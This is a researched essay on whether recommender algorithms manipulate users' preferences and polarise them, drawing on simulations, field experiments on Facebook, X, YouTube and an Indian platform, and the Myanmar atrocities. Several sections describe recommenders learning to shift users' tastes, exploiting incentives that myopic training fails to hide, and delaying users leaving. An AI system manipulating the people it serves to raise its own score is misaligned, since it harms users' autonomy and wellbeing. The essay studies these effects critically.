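In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan, Russell and a colleague tried to measure how unwelcome such changes are. They represented each simulated user's taste as an angle on a circle and started everyone near 130 degrees. They made users choose less randomly around 80 and 270 degrees, so that a recommender could get more engagement from users whose tastes had shifted there. Tastes changed according to a rule from an economic theory in which people lean towards preferences they expect to be easy to satisfy.

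The researchers then scored the items users chose under each recommender against three sets of tastes: the users' tastes at that moment, which measures ordinary engagement; the tastes they started with; and the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random, which the paper treats as a stand-in for "natural" change. A recommender that gives people what they want without changing their tastes should score well on all three.

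| Score over ten rounds | Myopic | Long-horizon | Long-horizon with a penalty for shifting users |
|---|---|---|---|
| By current tastes (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By starting tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By "natural" tastes | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement and drove users into one small region of the circle. Its total score, which included engagement, was 35% lower than the myopic recommender's, and the gap would be larger without engagement. The myopic recommender moved users in the same direction, but less. When the researchers added a penalty for moving people away from their starting and "natural" tastes, the long-horizon recommender largely stopped doing so but lost about 30% of its engagement, which is enough for a company to notice.

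These users were simulated as well, and the researchers chose conditions in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive. They state both points in the paper and add that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice. CITRIS, a University of California research institute, described the work less carefully. Its news item said the study "revealed that certain recommender systems try to manipulate user preferences", and the opening paragraphs do not mention that the users were simulated.

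It is also a mistake to count every departure from a baseline as bad. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, point out that people welcome some of the changes a recommender causes in them. One of the two dislikes mushrooms and would like to like them. A feed that changed this would be helpful, while one that deepened somebody's taste for a guilty pleasure might not be, and we can't tell the two apart by measuring how far the person has moved from where random recommendations would have left them. Ashton and Franklin think the system has to learn which preferences people want to have. They admit that this might not solve the problem, because a recommender could then try to change those wishes instead.

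### Can a myopic recommender pick up the incentive?

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike's work is mainly about how keeping a recommender myopic can fail to fix any trouble that long-horizon optimisation causes. A myopic recommender optimises only for immediate results. They call a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs, as when a feed alters its audience, "auto-induced distributional shift". In their terms, myopia hides the incentive to cause such shifts from the learner without removing it, and a change to the training method can reveal it.

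They demonstrated this with a game that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's score by half a point in the present round and raises it by a full point in the next. An agent that counts only the present round should therefore never cooperate, and agents trained in the ordinary way almost never did. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a program side by side and periodically replaces the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of the highest-scoring fifth. In large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, although each one still learned only from its score in the present round. Copies that happened to cooperate had raised their own later scores, so they were more likely to survive the next round of replacement.

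Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news service. Seeing an article made users more interested in its topic, and users who didn't care for the top article became less likely to return. The recommender's score was its accuracy in predicting which article a user would click. With population-based training, recommenders became accurate faster, but they also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. After a few hundred rounds, usually only one type of user remained. Russell does not mention in his passage that a recommender can become more accurate by losing the users whose clicks are hard to predict, without changing anybody's mind.

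The researchers tried to hide the incentive again by rotating the learners between copies of the environment, so no learner stayed long enough to benefit from the changes it made. This worked in the game but not in the news service.

Real platforms do something similar to the cull. If a company runs two versions of a feed for two months and keeps the one that retained more users, it is selecting for long-term results, even if it trained both versions only on the next click. Krueger and colleagues did not study this, and testing a few versions for two months is much weaker selection than thousands of rounds with a large population. Still, we can't learn everything that shaped a feed from its objective, even when the objective is public, as X's weighted sum now is.

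### The case against Russell's claim about today's feeds

zdgroff is Zach Freitas-Groff, who put the question to the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2021. Freitas-Groff did not doubt that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change its users, and was surprised only by Russell's claim that it was already happening. Making people more predictable is hard. Any gain from it, the post argues, would be swamped by noise, and by the much larger gain from showing people what they already want to click.

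In the ten-round example, suppose the provocative item shifts 5% of the people who see it. It then earns 5.035 clicks per user on average, against 5.0 for the neutral item. One user's total varies by about 1.6 clicks through chance alone, so the extra 0.035 would be too small to detect in one user or even a thousand. Each group would need roughly 17,000 users for the difference to reach twice its standard error, the usual measure of how far chance might have moved it.

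A large platform has far more users than that, so noise would not hide a broad pattern, such as a tendency for angry posts to make people more responsive. But a recommender has to choose among millions of items, and real users click far less often than those in the example. The objection therefore holds for effects specific to one video or to a few kinds of people, which would be very hard to find.

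A commenter called reallyeli raised a different difficulty: people click on extreme political content, so an algorithm that maximises clicks will show it to them anyway. Suppose we change the example so that the user clicks on the provocative item with probability 0.6 from the start. The myopic recommender then chooses it too, and the user shifts just as before. An outside observer sees the same posts and the same radicalised user, even though the recommender didn't choose the item because of its effect on the user. Freitas-Groff agreed that this was the simpler explanation and couldn't see why Russell had rejected it.

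*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) makes a similar point about the many recommenders that assume a user's preferences never change. When their recommendations do change those preferences, the effect is unintended, and the system has no way to represent it.

Other commenters defended Russell. One of them, nora, argued that there is strong pressure towards Russell's result if preferences are malleable and the algorithms are strong enough to detect this. nora thought both conditions were likely to hold. SamClarke asked what it would even mean for a current model to radicalise people "intentionally". If changing users is a good way to score well in training, training will favour models that do it, whether or not we call it intentional.

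In reply, reallyeli dropped the word and proposed a better question: if extreme content did not make people's views more predictable, would training still produce a model that recommends as much of it? reallyeli guessed that it would, because such content also gets clicks in the short term. Kasirzadeh and Evans later used almost exactly this test in their formal definition. They say a recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it would recommend something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences.

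The best test is therefore an item that gets fewer clicks now but changes people so that they click more later. reallyeli suggested offering an algorithm a choice between an item like that and a more clickable one, but wasn't sure that a natural example exists. In the simulation, right-wing articles shown to left-wing users were items of this kind. If a real feed kept showing people things they ignored or disliked, and they then consumed more of the opposite kind of content, that would be good evidence for Russell's mechanism. A feed full of popular outrage is not good evidence for it, because both explanations predict such a feed.

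### Long-horizon recommenders on real platforms

Platforms have used reinforcement learning for years, so Russell's claim can't be dismissed on the grounds that every feed is myopic. Another commenter in the forum thread, Flodorner, pointed to a 2018 paper in which Facebook used it to decide when to send notifications, and said the paper had made them noticeably more concerned. YouTube has used it to choose candidate videos. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) tabulates YouTube's live experiments, which Chen and colleagues reported in 2019. The best result was a 0.85% increase in viewing time, but that figure measures the effect of improving the learning method, not the difference between a system that plans and one that doesn't.

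In *RecoMind*, Pinterest engineers (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested a reinforcement-learning recommender against the usual one-step kind on a video platform. The new system increased the number of videos people watched for more than ten seconds by 15.81%, a large gain for this field.

The system's training limited what it could learn about changing people. It trained on simulated users, whose reactions came from the company's existing model for predicting feedback. Within each session, the simulator kept its description of the user's general interests fixed and updated only the list of recent videos and reactions. The system could learn that one video puts people in the mood for another, as long as the existing model had already picked up that pattern. It could not learn to change someone's general interests over several months, because no simulated user ever changed in that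 way.

Some companies design their recommenders for longer-term results. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, built a system to increase the long-term value of each viewer's relationship with each creator. According to *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025), the system raised revenue on a live-streaming feed by 38.64%. In a later test on 20% of the users of the main short-video feed, average watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. Pinterest has tried a simpler approach, ranking posts partly by whether people are likely to save them and return to them later. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group, in which clicks on saved posts that people revisited rose by around 1%.

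Recommenders that use reinforcement learning are still exceptions. Ben Ayed and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the use of reinforcement learning in web-scale recommenders "remains scarce". Matveev and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that engineers typically optimise recommenders for immediate feedback. They added that two newer systems that do use reinforcement learning, OneRec and OxygenREC, in practice learn to agree with an existing ranking model and do not optimise long-term reward.

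All of these live tests report engagement or revenue. To test Russell's claim, a company would have to run a myopic and a long-horizon feed side by side and also measure what users want and believe, preferably outside the feed. Freitas-Groff proposed a similar test in 2021. Researchers would give one group of people a recommender and another group none, then put both in the same environment and see whether the first group had become more predictable.

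### Has the user changed, or has the system learned?

An experiment described in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) shows why clicks alone can't settle whether a recommender has an incentive to change its users. A large short-video platform wanted people to go to bed, so between 1 and 5 a.m. it boosted short videos in which celebrities told viewers to get some rest. It did this for a random selection of users, so the researchers could compare them with everybody else.

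Among users in the campaign, late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use of the platform by 2.18%. The increase lasted for weeks after the platform removed the boost. At first sight, this looks like a real-life case of the ten-round example, in which a brief exposure to an unusual item is followed by a lasting rise in engagement.

Luo and colleagues instead think that many of these users had always liked celebrity videos, but the recommender had not detected this because it rarely showed them any. The campaign made it show them these videos. The users watched, and the system updated its estimate of what they liked and kept showing them more celebrity content. On this account, the users' tastes stayed the same and the feed matched them better. The researchers support this with records showing that the platform changed its mix of recommendations after the campaign.

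Their explanation is plausible, but a change in the users would produce similar data. Ashton and Franklin make the general point that when a system keeps learning from the people it influences, it becomes hard to tell whether the system has discovered their preferences or altered them. A study of Amazon, which HackerNoon's *Ensuring Ethical AI* reproduces, examined more than 50,000 users and found that it had become harder over time for them to move away from their established preferences. But the calculation worked only for certain users, so the result may not apply to Amazon's customers in general.

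A feed might keep someone up until 3 a.m. by discovering what they already like or by changing them. Which explanation is right may not matter much to the person lying awake, since nobody set out to keep people up and the feed's objective did not include their sleep. But it does affect what to expect from better recommenders. If feeds mostly discover what people already like, a better recommender will run out of things to discover, but if feeds change people, it might not reach such a limit.

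### What a more capable recommender could do

Krueger and colleagues found some evidence that a recommender's capability affects how much it changes its users. In their news service, population-based training led to extra change only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Below that level, it produced less change than ordinary training. A weak learner may be unable to find an incentive that a stronger one would exploit, so the modest behaviour of today's feeds is little reassurance about later ones.

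Still, a recommender could become very good at changing its users without becoming any more like the machine Russell warns about, which resists being switched off. Kasirzadeh and Evans's program tracked only six numbers, which recorded how many articles of each kind it had shown and how many of each the user had clicked. That was enough for it to learn to polarise people, but it fell far short of strategic awareness in Carlsmith's sense. If a system like this did serious damage, it would be through the people it had polarised.

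Long-horizon optimisation gives a recommender one faint resemblance to a machine that resists being switched off. In the Pinterest system, reward stops when the user leaves and the session ends, so training favours whatever keeps people watching. The user closing the app is the closest thing this system has to an off switch, and the system learned to delay it by choosing the next video, which was the only thing it controlled. In the live test, sessions that already had at least ten interactions became 4.71% deeper.

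## How much do feeds and targeted adverts change what people think?

Since 2020, researchers have altered real users' feeds at random and then asked those users about politics, to find out how far a feed can move people's opinions. These experiments can show whether a feed changes people's views, but they cannot confirm Russell's explanation of why it might make people more extreme.

Researchers usually report the results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers are spread. If the answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.12 standard deviations moves someone from the middle of the population to ahead of about 55% of it. A shift of 0.03 moves them ahead of about 51%. Many of the experiments also measure affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Surveys usually have people rate each side on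 a "feeling thermometer" from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 (warm).

### The Facebook and Instagram experiments of 2020

Around the 2020 US presidential election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics to alter the feeds of users who agreed to take part. The academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication. But the company was closely involved in choosing the questions and methods, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023). Michael Wagner, the professor who evaluated the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that made the researchers less independent.

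Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, replaced the ranking algorithm on some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds with a newest-first order for three months. People spent much less time on both platforms. On Facebook, they saw about half as much uncivil content, but over two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources. The change had no detectable effect on how polarised they were or how much they knew about politics. In a companion experiment that Iyer describes, the researchers removed all reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. People saw less political news, but their polarisation and their support for political violence did not detectably change.

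The best-documented of these experiments tested whether "echo chambers" polarise people. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, moved every post from friends, pages and groups that shared a user's political leaning lower in the user's feed, including non-political posts. This cut the share of like-minded posts from 53.7% to 36.2%. After the election, they compared 23,377 users on eight measures of attitudes, such as affective polarisation and belief in false claims, and found no measurable effect on any. They could rule out changes of 0.12 standard deviations or more, and seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 of zero.

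Nyhan and colleagues suggest several reasons for this. Political posts made up only about 7% of what the median user saw, and Facebook is one of many sources of information. People are also hard to persuade during a bitter election. And users partly offset the change because they were more likely to click on the like-minded posts they still saw.

Leaving the platforms altogether had slightly more effect. In Allcott and Gentzkow (2024), *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election*, a random subset of the roughly 35,000 users studied deactivated their accounts for the six weeks before the vote. They participated less in politics, mainly online, and those who left Facebook knew less general news. Leaving Facebook may also have slightly reduced support for Donald Trump, but that result did not meet the significance threshold set in advance.

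### Switching X's algorithm on

All these experiments took something away from people who had already used it, often for years. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also tested the opposite change, switching people to an algorithmic feed. In 2023, X let users choose between the algorithmic "For You" feed and a chronological feed of the accounts they followed, so the researchers could run an experiment without the company's help. They randomly assigned American users to one feed or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had previously used the chronological feed and 3,759 the algorithmic one.

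The table shows the average effect of each switch in standard deviations, compared with people who stayed on their original feed.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that the criminal investigations into Trump were unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
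| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching the algorithm on made people's views more conservative. About 25% of those who switched it on thought the investigations into Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched it on were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to think well of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Switching the algorithm off had no statistically significant effects, and neither switch changed which party people supported or how they felt about the other party.

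The researchers attribute the asymmetry mainly to the accounts people followed. When they compared the two feeds for the same users, conservative posts were about 20% more common in the algorithmic feed, posts by political activists were 27% more common, and posts by news organisations were 58% less common. Some people who had just switched to the algorithmic feed began following the conservative activists it showed them. By the end of the study, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

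People who had used the algorithm for years had probably already followed such accounts. When the researchers switched the algorithm off, these people still followed the accounts and kept seeing their posts. Luo and colleagues traced the lasting effect of their late-night campaign to what the recommender had learned, but on X the effect seems to have lasted because of the accounts users followed.

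If this explanation is right, the Meta experiments could have found no effect even if Facebook's algorithm had changed people's politics years earlier. But the asymmetry could also arise because people who choose a chronological feed differ from those who keep the default. In this sample, those who chose it were slightly older, more educated and more interested in hard news. The asymmetry remained when the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they could not adjust for personality.

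The shift also seems to differ from the one Russell described, in which each side becomes more extreme. X's feed moved opinion in one direction, and the effect seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. Walter Quattrociocchi, one of the outside experts in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks the shift may be a by-product of ranking by engagement, because the most engaging political posts happened to be conservative. Gauthier and colleagues add that the effect may depend on the preferences of a platform's owner. An owner could also set out to move opinion deliberately, without an algorithm having to learn how.

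### Moving hostile posts up or down

A chronological feed removes good and bad posts alike, so it is an imprecise test of whether hostile content polarises people. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a more precise method in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, and *Science* published their results in 2025. They recruited 1,256 X users to install a browser extension that intercepted their feeds and reordered them within about three seconds. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and distrust of other people. The extension treated posts with at least four of these features as hostile.

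The extension left the feed unchanged for the first three days of the ten-day experiment. It then pushed hostile posts far down the feed for some participants, who saw 91% fewer of them than a comparison group. Their feelings towards the other party became 2.1 degrees warmer. For others it added hostile posts, raising their exposure by 23%, and their feelings became 2.5 degrees cooler. The researchers compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in American polarisation. The margins of error are wide, and either effect could plausibly be close to zero or above four degrees. The extra posts also made people angrier and sadder while scrolling, but this effect was gone by the final survey.

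In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested whether a platform could sustain this kind of improvement. They held a competition for better ranking methods, chose three entries and added two methods of their own. One method moved posts that showed compassion or careful reasoning up the feed and moved insults and moral outrage down. Another inserted stories from 95 credible news outlets. For six months around the 2024 election, a browser extension applied one of the five methods, or none, to the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 people.

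Across all five methods, affective polarisation fell by about 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards the two sides shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt less warmly towards their own side. The two methods described above had the clearest effects, each slightly over 0.04 standard deviations. People's trust in others rose by 1.7 points out of 100. The researchers found no significant effect on support for partisan violence, which is closer to the outcomes that could threaten a country. They acknowledge that some scholars find little evidence that affective polarisation leads to political violence.

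Comparing the two experiments suggests that the effect of reordering a feed levels off quickly. Piccardi and colleagues found that the first week of a calmer feed added 2.1 degrees of warmth. If every later week had added as much, four months would have added more than 30 degrees, but Stray and colleagues measured a change of 1.5 degrees after months of treatment. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different ranking methods and slightly different measures.

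Platforms may be able to make such changes without losing much of users' time. Under the new methods, people spent about 22 seconds less per day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X.

### Why X's feed showed people posts they disliked

The amount of hostile content in a feed depends on what the feed rewards. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the feeds of 715 American X users with the users' stated values. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), an article from the university where the work began, explains the method. Each participant completed a survey on 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, and the researchers scored the posts in that person's two feeds for the same values. Posts from accounts people followed tended to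 match their values, but the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with those values.

The researchers trace this largely to replies. People mostly liked and reposted things they agreed with, but often replied to things that annoyed them. Replies were only 6.8% of interactions, yet they seemed to have an outsized influence on what the algorithm showed next. The pattern was stronger among Democrats. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, partly confirmed this. Bier said that the part of the system that predicts replies had been the largest source of ragebait, and that X had since reduced the problem about tenfold by giving much more weight to predicted replies to friends' posts.

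An earlier audit of Twitter points the same way. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) found that Twitter's engagement-based ranking amplified emotional posts hostile to the other side, which users said made them feel worse. Even combined with Piccardi's, these findings do not establish that ranking by engagement polarises people. Piccardi's team found that hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate political ones, although political posts overall got more than other posts. Epstein's study was observational, and recorded what people saw without testing whether they changed their minds.

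### Does YouTube lead people to extreme videos?

The usual worry about YouTube is that each recommendation is a little more extreme than the last. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer* (2022) tested this with "sock puppets", automated accounts that researchers train to resemble viewers with particular politics. It reports that the site recommended more and more videos matching each account's leaning, and that the recommendations became progressively more extreme.

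*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) compared recommendations with what real people choose and found a more reassuring result. Some bots copied the viewing patterns of real users, while others followed a fixed rule, such as watching only recommended videos. On average, the bots that relied on recommendations watched less partisan material than the bots that copied people, and the difference was greatest for the heaviest viewers of partisan videos. When a bot with a partisan viewing history switched to moderate videos, the recommendations beside each video stopped reflecting that history after about 30 videos. The homepage adjusted more slowly.

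Both results can be true. Suppose 10% of the videos on the site are partisan, and a viewer whose own choices are 60% partisan gets recommendations that are 40% partisan. An audit would show that the recommender is biased towards the viewer's politics, but its recommendations would still be less partisan than the viewer's own choices. For that viewer, the site's search box and channel subscriptions could matter more than its recommender.

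The comparison still doesn't rule out an effect from YouTube's recommendations. Years of earlier recommendations may have partly shaped the real viewers' choices, and a bot has no opinions to change. Stray and colleagues cite 2025 experiments by Liu and colleagues in which people used a YouTube-like site with slanted recommendations. Short exposure had only limited polarising effects, but Stray's team warns that results from simulated platforms might not apply to real ones.

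### Do targeted political adverts persuade people?

Removing political adverts had no detectable effect on users' political views or turnout in one of the Meta experiments, although advert targeting might seem more dangerous than a feed because the advertiser intends to change what somebody does. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, in which researchers removed these adverts from the feeds of random groups of users for six weeks before the 2020 election. It involved 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram, and found no detectable effect on knowledge, polarisation, opinions of the candidates or turnout. This was true of Democrats and Republicans separately, so opposite effects on the two parties were not cancelling out.

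This experiment compared targeted adverts with no adverts, so it can't show whether personal targeting makes an advert more persuasive. To test that, researchers would have to show some people an advert chosen for them and others the advert that works best on average. Still, if the campaign's targeted adverts together changed people's opinions too little to detect, the targeting can't have added much, unless untargeted adverts would have driven voters away.

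A campaign that tried harder to convert people might do better. Most of the presidential adverts went to the party's own supporters, and the most common type asked for donations. This is to be expected from an auction that ranks adverts by bid and predicted clicks, since supporters are more likely to click on a request for money than opponents are to click on an argument. The results suggest that the advert system of 2020 did little to persuade people, but they don't show how well targeted adverts designed to persuade could work.

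### What these experiments miss

Almost every experiment so far changed the feeds of separate individuals for a few weeks or months. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, argue that such experiments tend to underestimate the effects of social media, because it works through interactions between people and over long periods. They accept that experiments can also overestimate them.

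Studies that take a feed away probably underestimate what it did over years of use. Bak-Coleman's team compares most of the experiments to testing a language app by asking long-time users to stop for a week. The users would still speak the language, even if the app had taught it to them. On X, for example, switching the algorithm on had an effect that switching it off did not reverse. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026) makes a related point about children. A government considering an age limit needs to know what happens when a whole generation joins social media, but experiments mostly show what happens when a few people briefly quit.

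An effect that researchers measure the day after an experiment may also fade within a month, in which case multiplying a one-week effect by years of use would exaggerate the total. The effects in the reordering experiments levelled off quickly, which is a reason for caution about such estimates, although those experiments involved people whose views had formed long before.

**Effects on a whole society.** In an experiment described by Bak-Coleman and colleagues, Facebook showed users a message that let them tell their friends they had voted and see how many others had. The message directly produced about 60,000 extra votes, and friends of the people who saw it cast another 280,000. Counting only the direct effect would have missed more than four-fifths of the total. Experiments that give one person a chronological feed have a similar problem. That person still sees posts that friends found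 through the algorithm, so both groups in the comparison are partly exposed to it, and the measured difference shrinks.

A change in one person can also provoke resistance in others. If a feed moves some voters to the right and this alarms and mobilises voters on the left, the country as a whole could move right by less than the sum of the individual effects, or even move left. Influence can spread beyond a platform's users. Belén Laspra, another of the experts quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, notes that only about a fifth of American adults say they use X, but journalists and politicians bring what they see there into newspapers and parliaments.

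Researchers could measure more of this by changing the feeds of whole groups of friends at once. Companies have tested their own products this way for years, but the academic experiments with Meta assigned people individually. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026), in *Open Platform Field Experiments*, point out that collaborations with platforms are rare and selective. They propose using open networks such as Bluesky, where researchers can build and test a feed themselves.

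When an experiment gives a few thousand users a new feed, nobody has a reason to write different posts for them. If a platform changed its ranking for everybody, people who write posts for a living would adapt, as YouTube's video makers did when the site rewarded clicks. Stray and colleagues expect this adaptation to make a calmer algorithm more effective than it was in their experiment. By the same reasoning, such experiments probably understate the harm from a feed that rewards outrage. The size of this effect is unknown, and creators might learn to game a calmer algorithm, which would reduce its benefits.

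Most of this research comes from the United States, a rich country with two dominant parties and plenty of news outside social media. Effects elsewhere could be larger, especially where a single platform supplies most of the news, or smaller where politics takes up less of the feed. None of the experiments took place in a country as close to mass violence as Myanmar was in 2017.

The best evidence from outside the US comes from India. For *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) worked with a TikTok-like platform that has about 200 million users. The platform replaced its recommendations with randomly chosen posts for 2 million users and kept the ordinary feed for another 6 million. Over a month, people with the random feed spent 35% less time on the platform and saw 27% fewer posts attacking or threatening India's Muslim minority, the study's main focus. A follow-up survey found no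 difference in political attitudes, and was precise enough to rule out a shift of 5 percentage points. This is reassuring, but removing the algorithm for a month has the same weakness as the Meta experiments.

An average can also hide a large change in very few people. Suppose, for illustration, that a feed drives one user in 100,000 to violence. On a platform with 200 million users, that would be 2,000 people. A sample the size of the one in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* would have less than a one-in-ten chance of including any of them, and one such person's survey answers would not visibly move the average. People planning violence are also unlikely to volunteer for a university study that records their feed. A finding of no average effect is therefore weak evidence that a feed doesn't cause this kind of harm.

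Crime data can be more informative than surveys here. Kalra cites research by Müller and Schwarz, who found that anti-immigrant hate crimes fell when outside events reduced people's use of social media. Their finding covers social media as a whole, including messages between friends, and doesn't isolate the recommender's effect.

In Kalra's study, users who had previously seen the largest number of hateful posts saw about half as many with the random feed, and the number they shared fell by 34%. But they shared a larger proportion of the ones they did see. They also spent less time on the platform and said in a survey that they were spending more time on other platforms. The algorithm had been supplying many of the hateful posts they saw, but many of them went looking for such posts when the feed showed them fewer.

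## Could they raise the risk of nuclear war or a deadly pandemic?

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that today's AI could be dangerous without killing anyone directly. To deal with nuclear weapons, dangerous pathogens and a warming climate, they say, humanity needs working governments and some agreement about the facts. If recommenders damage either, those dangers get worse. Even a feed that changes opinions only slightly could therefore matter to human survival if it weakened whatever keeps wars from starting and epidemics from spreading.

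### From the feed to the catastrophe

The paper sets out the argument in a diagram, with current AI on the left, known existential risks on the right, and arrows showing how one might affect another. For recommenders, the first arrow runs from AI to social media. The paper says that ranking by engagement favours emotional posts, especially angry ones. This polarises people, who then spread more misinformation, and governments and other groups that want to sow division take advantage.

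More experiments address this first link than any other, and most found little or no change in attitudes. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen wrote in 2022, before most of those results came out.

The next arrow leads from social media to politics. If voters are more polarised, their representatives may refuse to compromise, which would make it harder to pass laws against serious dangers. A poorly informed public is also an easier target for campaigns such as Russia's interference in the 2016 US election, and these can reduce trust in democratic government. The paper calls these general risk factors, because a deadlocked government would respond badly to almost any threat.

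Two more arrows run directly from social media to pandemics and climate change. In a pandemic, quarantines, masks and vaccines only work if enough people cooperate. Climate policy needs the public and politicians to accept that there is a problem and agree on what to do about it. The climate route is the hardest to extend to extinction, since neither Ord nor RAND's team expected ordinary warming to kill everyone.

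An arrow in the diagram means an effect is plausible, and the paper assigns no probabilities to the arrows. It suggests that an effect with more arrows might matter more, but calls such deductions "speculative at best". A chain of plausible links can be very weak overall. If each of four links passes on a tenth of the change it receives, only one ten-thousandth of the original change reaches the end.

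### Facebook in Myanmar

Myanmar is the most serious case in which a feed may have contributed to mass killing. In August 2017 the army began a campaign against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in the west of the country. Soldiers killed thousands of people, raped women and girls, and burned hundreds of villages. According to Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022), more than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh, over 80% of those who had lived in northern Rakhine State.

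*Social Media Alone Isn't Making Us More Intolerant* (Samet, Arriola and Matanock, 2025) reports that the share of Myanmar's population using the internet rose from 0.25% in 2010 to more than a quarter by 2016, with about 95% of users going online through Facebook. The site filled with posts that called the Rohingya invaders and dogs. Much of this was organised, and UN investigators found that the army was behind dozens of seemingly unrelated Facebook pages that spread hatred of the Rohingya (Prothom Alo, *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech*, 2024).

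In its 2018 report on the atrocities, a United Nations fact-finding mission called the role of social media significant and Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate". It also found that the army had led the attacks and had equipped and directed the civilians who joined in. Earlier that year the mission's chair, Marzuki Darusman, had gone further, saying social media had played a "determining role", according to Time. In the report, the mission did not estimate how much of the violence Facebook had caused, and called for an independent investigation of that question.

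Facebook had meanwhile commissioned a review from BSR, a non-profit that advises companies on human rights. BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) drew on interviews with about 60 people in Myanmar and with Facebook's staff. It concluded that people had used Facebook to incite violence, but that the relationship between posts and offline harm was "not fully understood". It also warned that overestimating Facebook's part could distract from what the government and army had done. One interviewee told BSR that "Facebook isn't the problem; the context is the problem." Warofka (2018), in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, accepted on Facebook's behalf that the company hadn't done enough to prevent people from using the site to incite violence.

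Neither investigation examined the ranking system. Chris Sidoti, a member of the UN mission, told Amnesty International that the mission had no information about how Facebook's algorithms worked. Amnesty had more evidence because the whistle-blower Frances Haugen had since leaked a large set of internal company documents. It concluded that Meta had "substantially contributed" to the abuses, and that the ranking system had actively promoted hatred that would otherwise have reached fewer people.

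The clearest number in its report comes from a leaked document about a video by U Wirathu, a leading anti-Rohingya figure. More than 70% of the video's views came from "chaining", in which Facebook automatically plays another video when one ends. This is direct evidence that a recommender spread incitement, but it dates from 2020, three years after the massacres. The evidence from before the massacres is more anecdotal. In 2014 Facebook released peace-themed stickers that users could put on hateful posts to object to them. Activists noticed that the algorithm seemed to count each sticker as a sign that someone had enjoyed the post, and showed the post to more people.

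From 2016, Facebook's Instant Articles programme also paid publishers in Myanmar a share of advertising income based on how many clicks and views they attracted. According to the researcher Victoire Rio, six of the ten websites in Myanmar with the most engagement on Facebook in 2015 belonged to legitimate news organisations. By 2017 only two did, and by 2018 none. Clickbait sites had replaced them, and some earned thousands of dollars a month. Rio told Amnesty International that many of these sites spread stories about Muslims hiding weapons in mosques, and that some of the owners ran them only to make money. Something similar happened when YouTube rewarded clicks, but in Myanmar an army was preparing to attack the people in the stories.

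Some of the incitement did not need a ranking system to spread. In September 2017 people forwarded two chain messages to one another, one warning Buddhists that Muslims were about to attack and the other warning Muslims that Buddhists were. Rio suspected, though, that the senders had found their recipients through Facebook groups. After the messages circulated, mobs attacked Muslim homes and a mosque in two towns.

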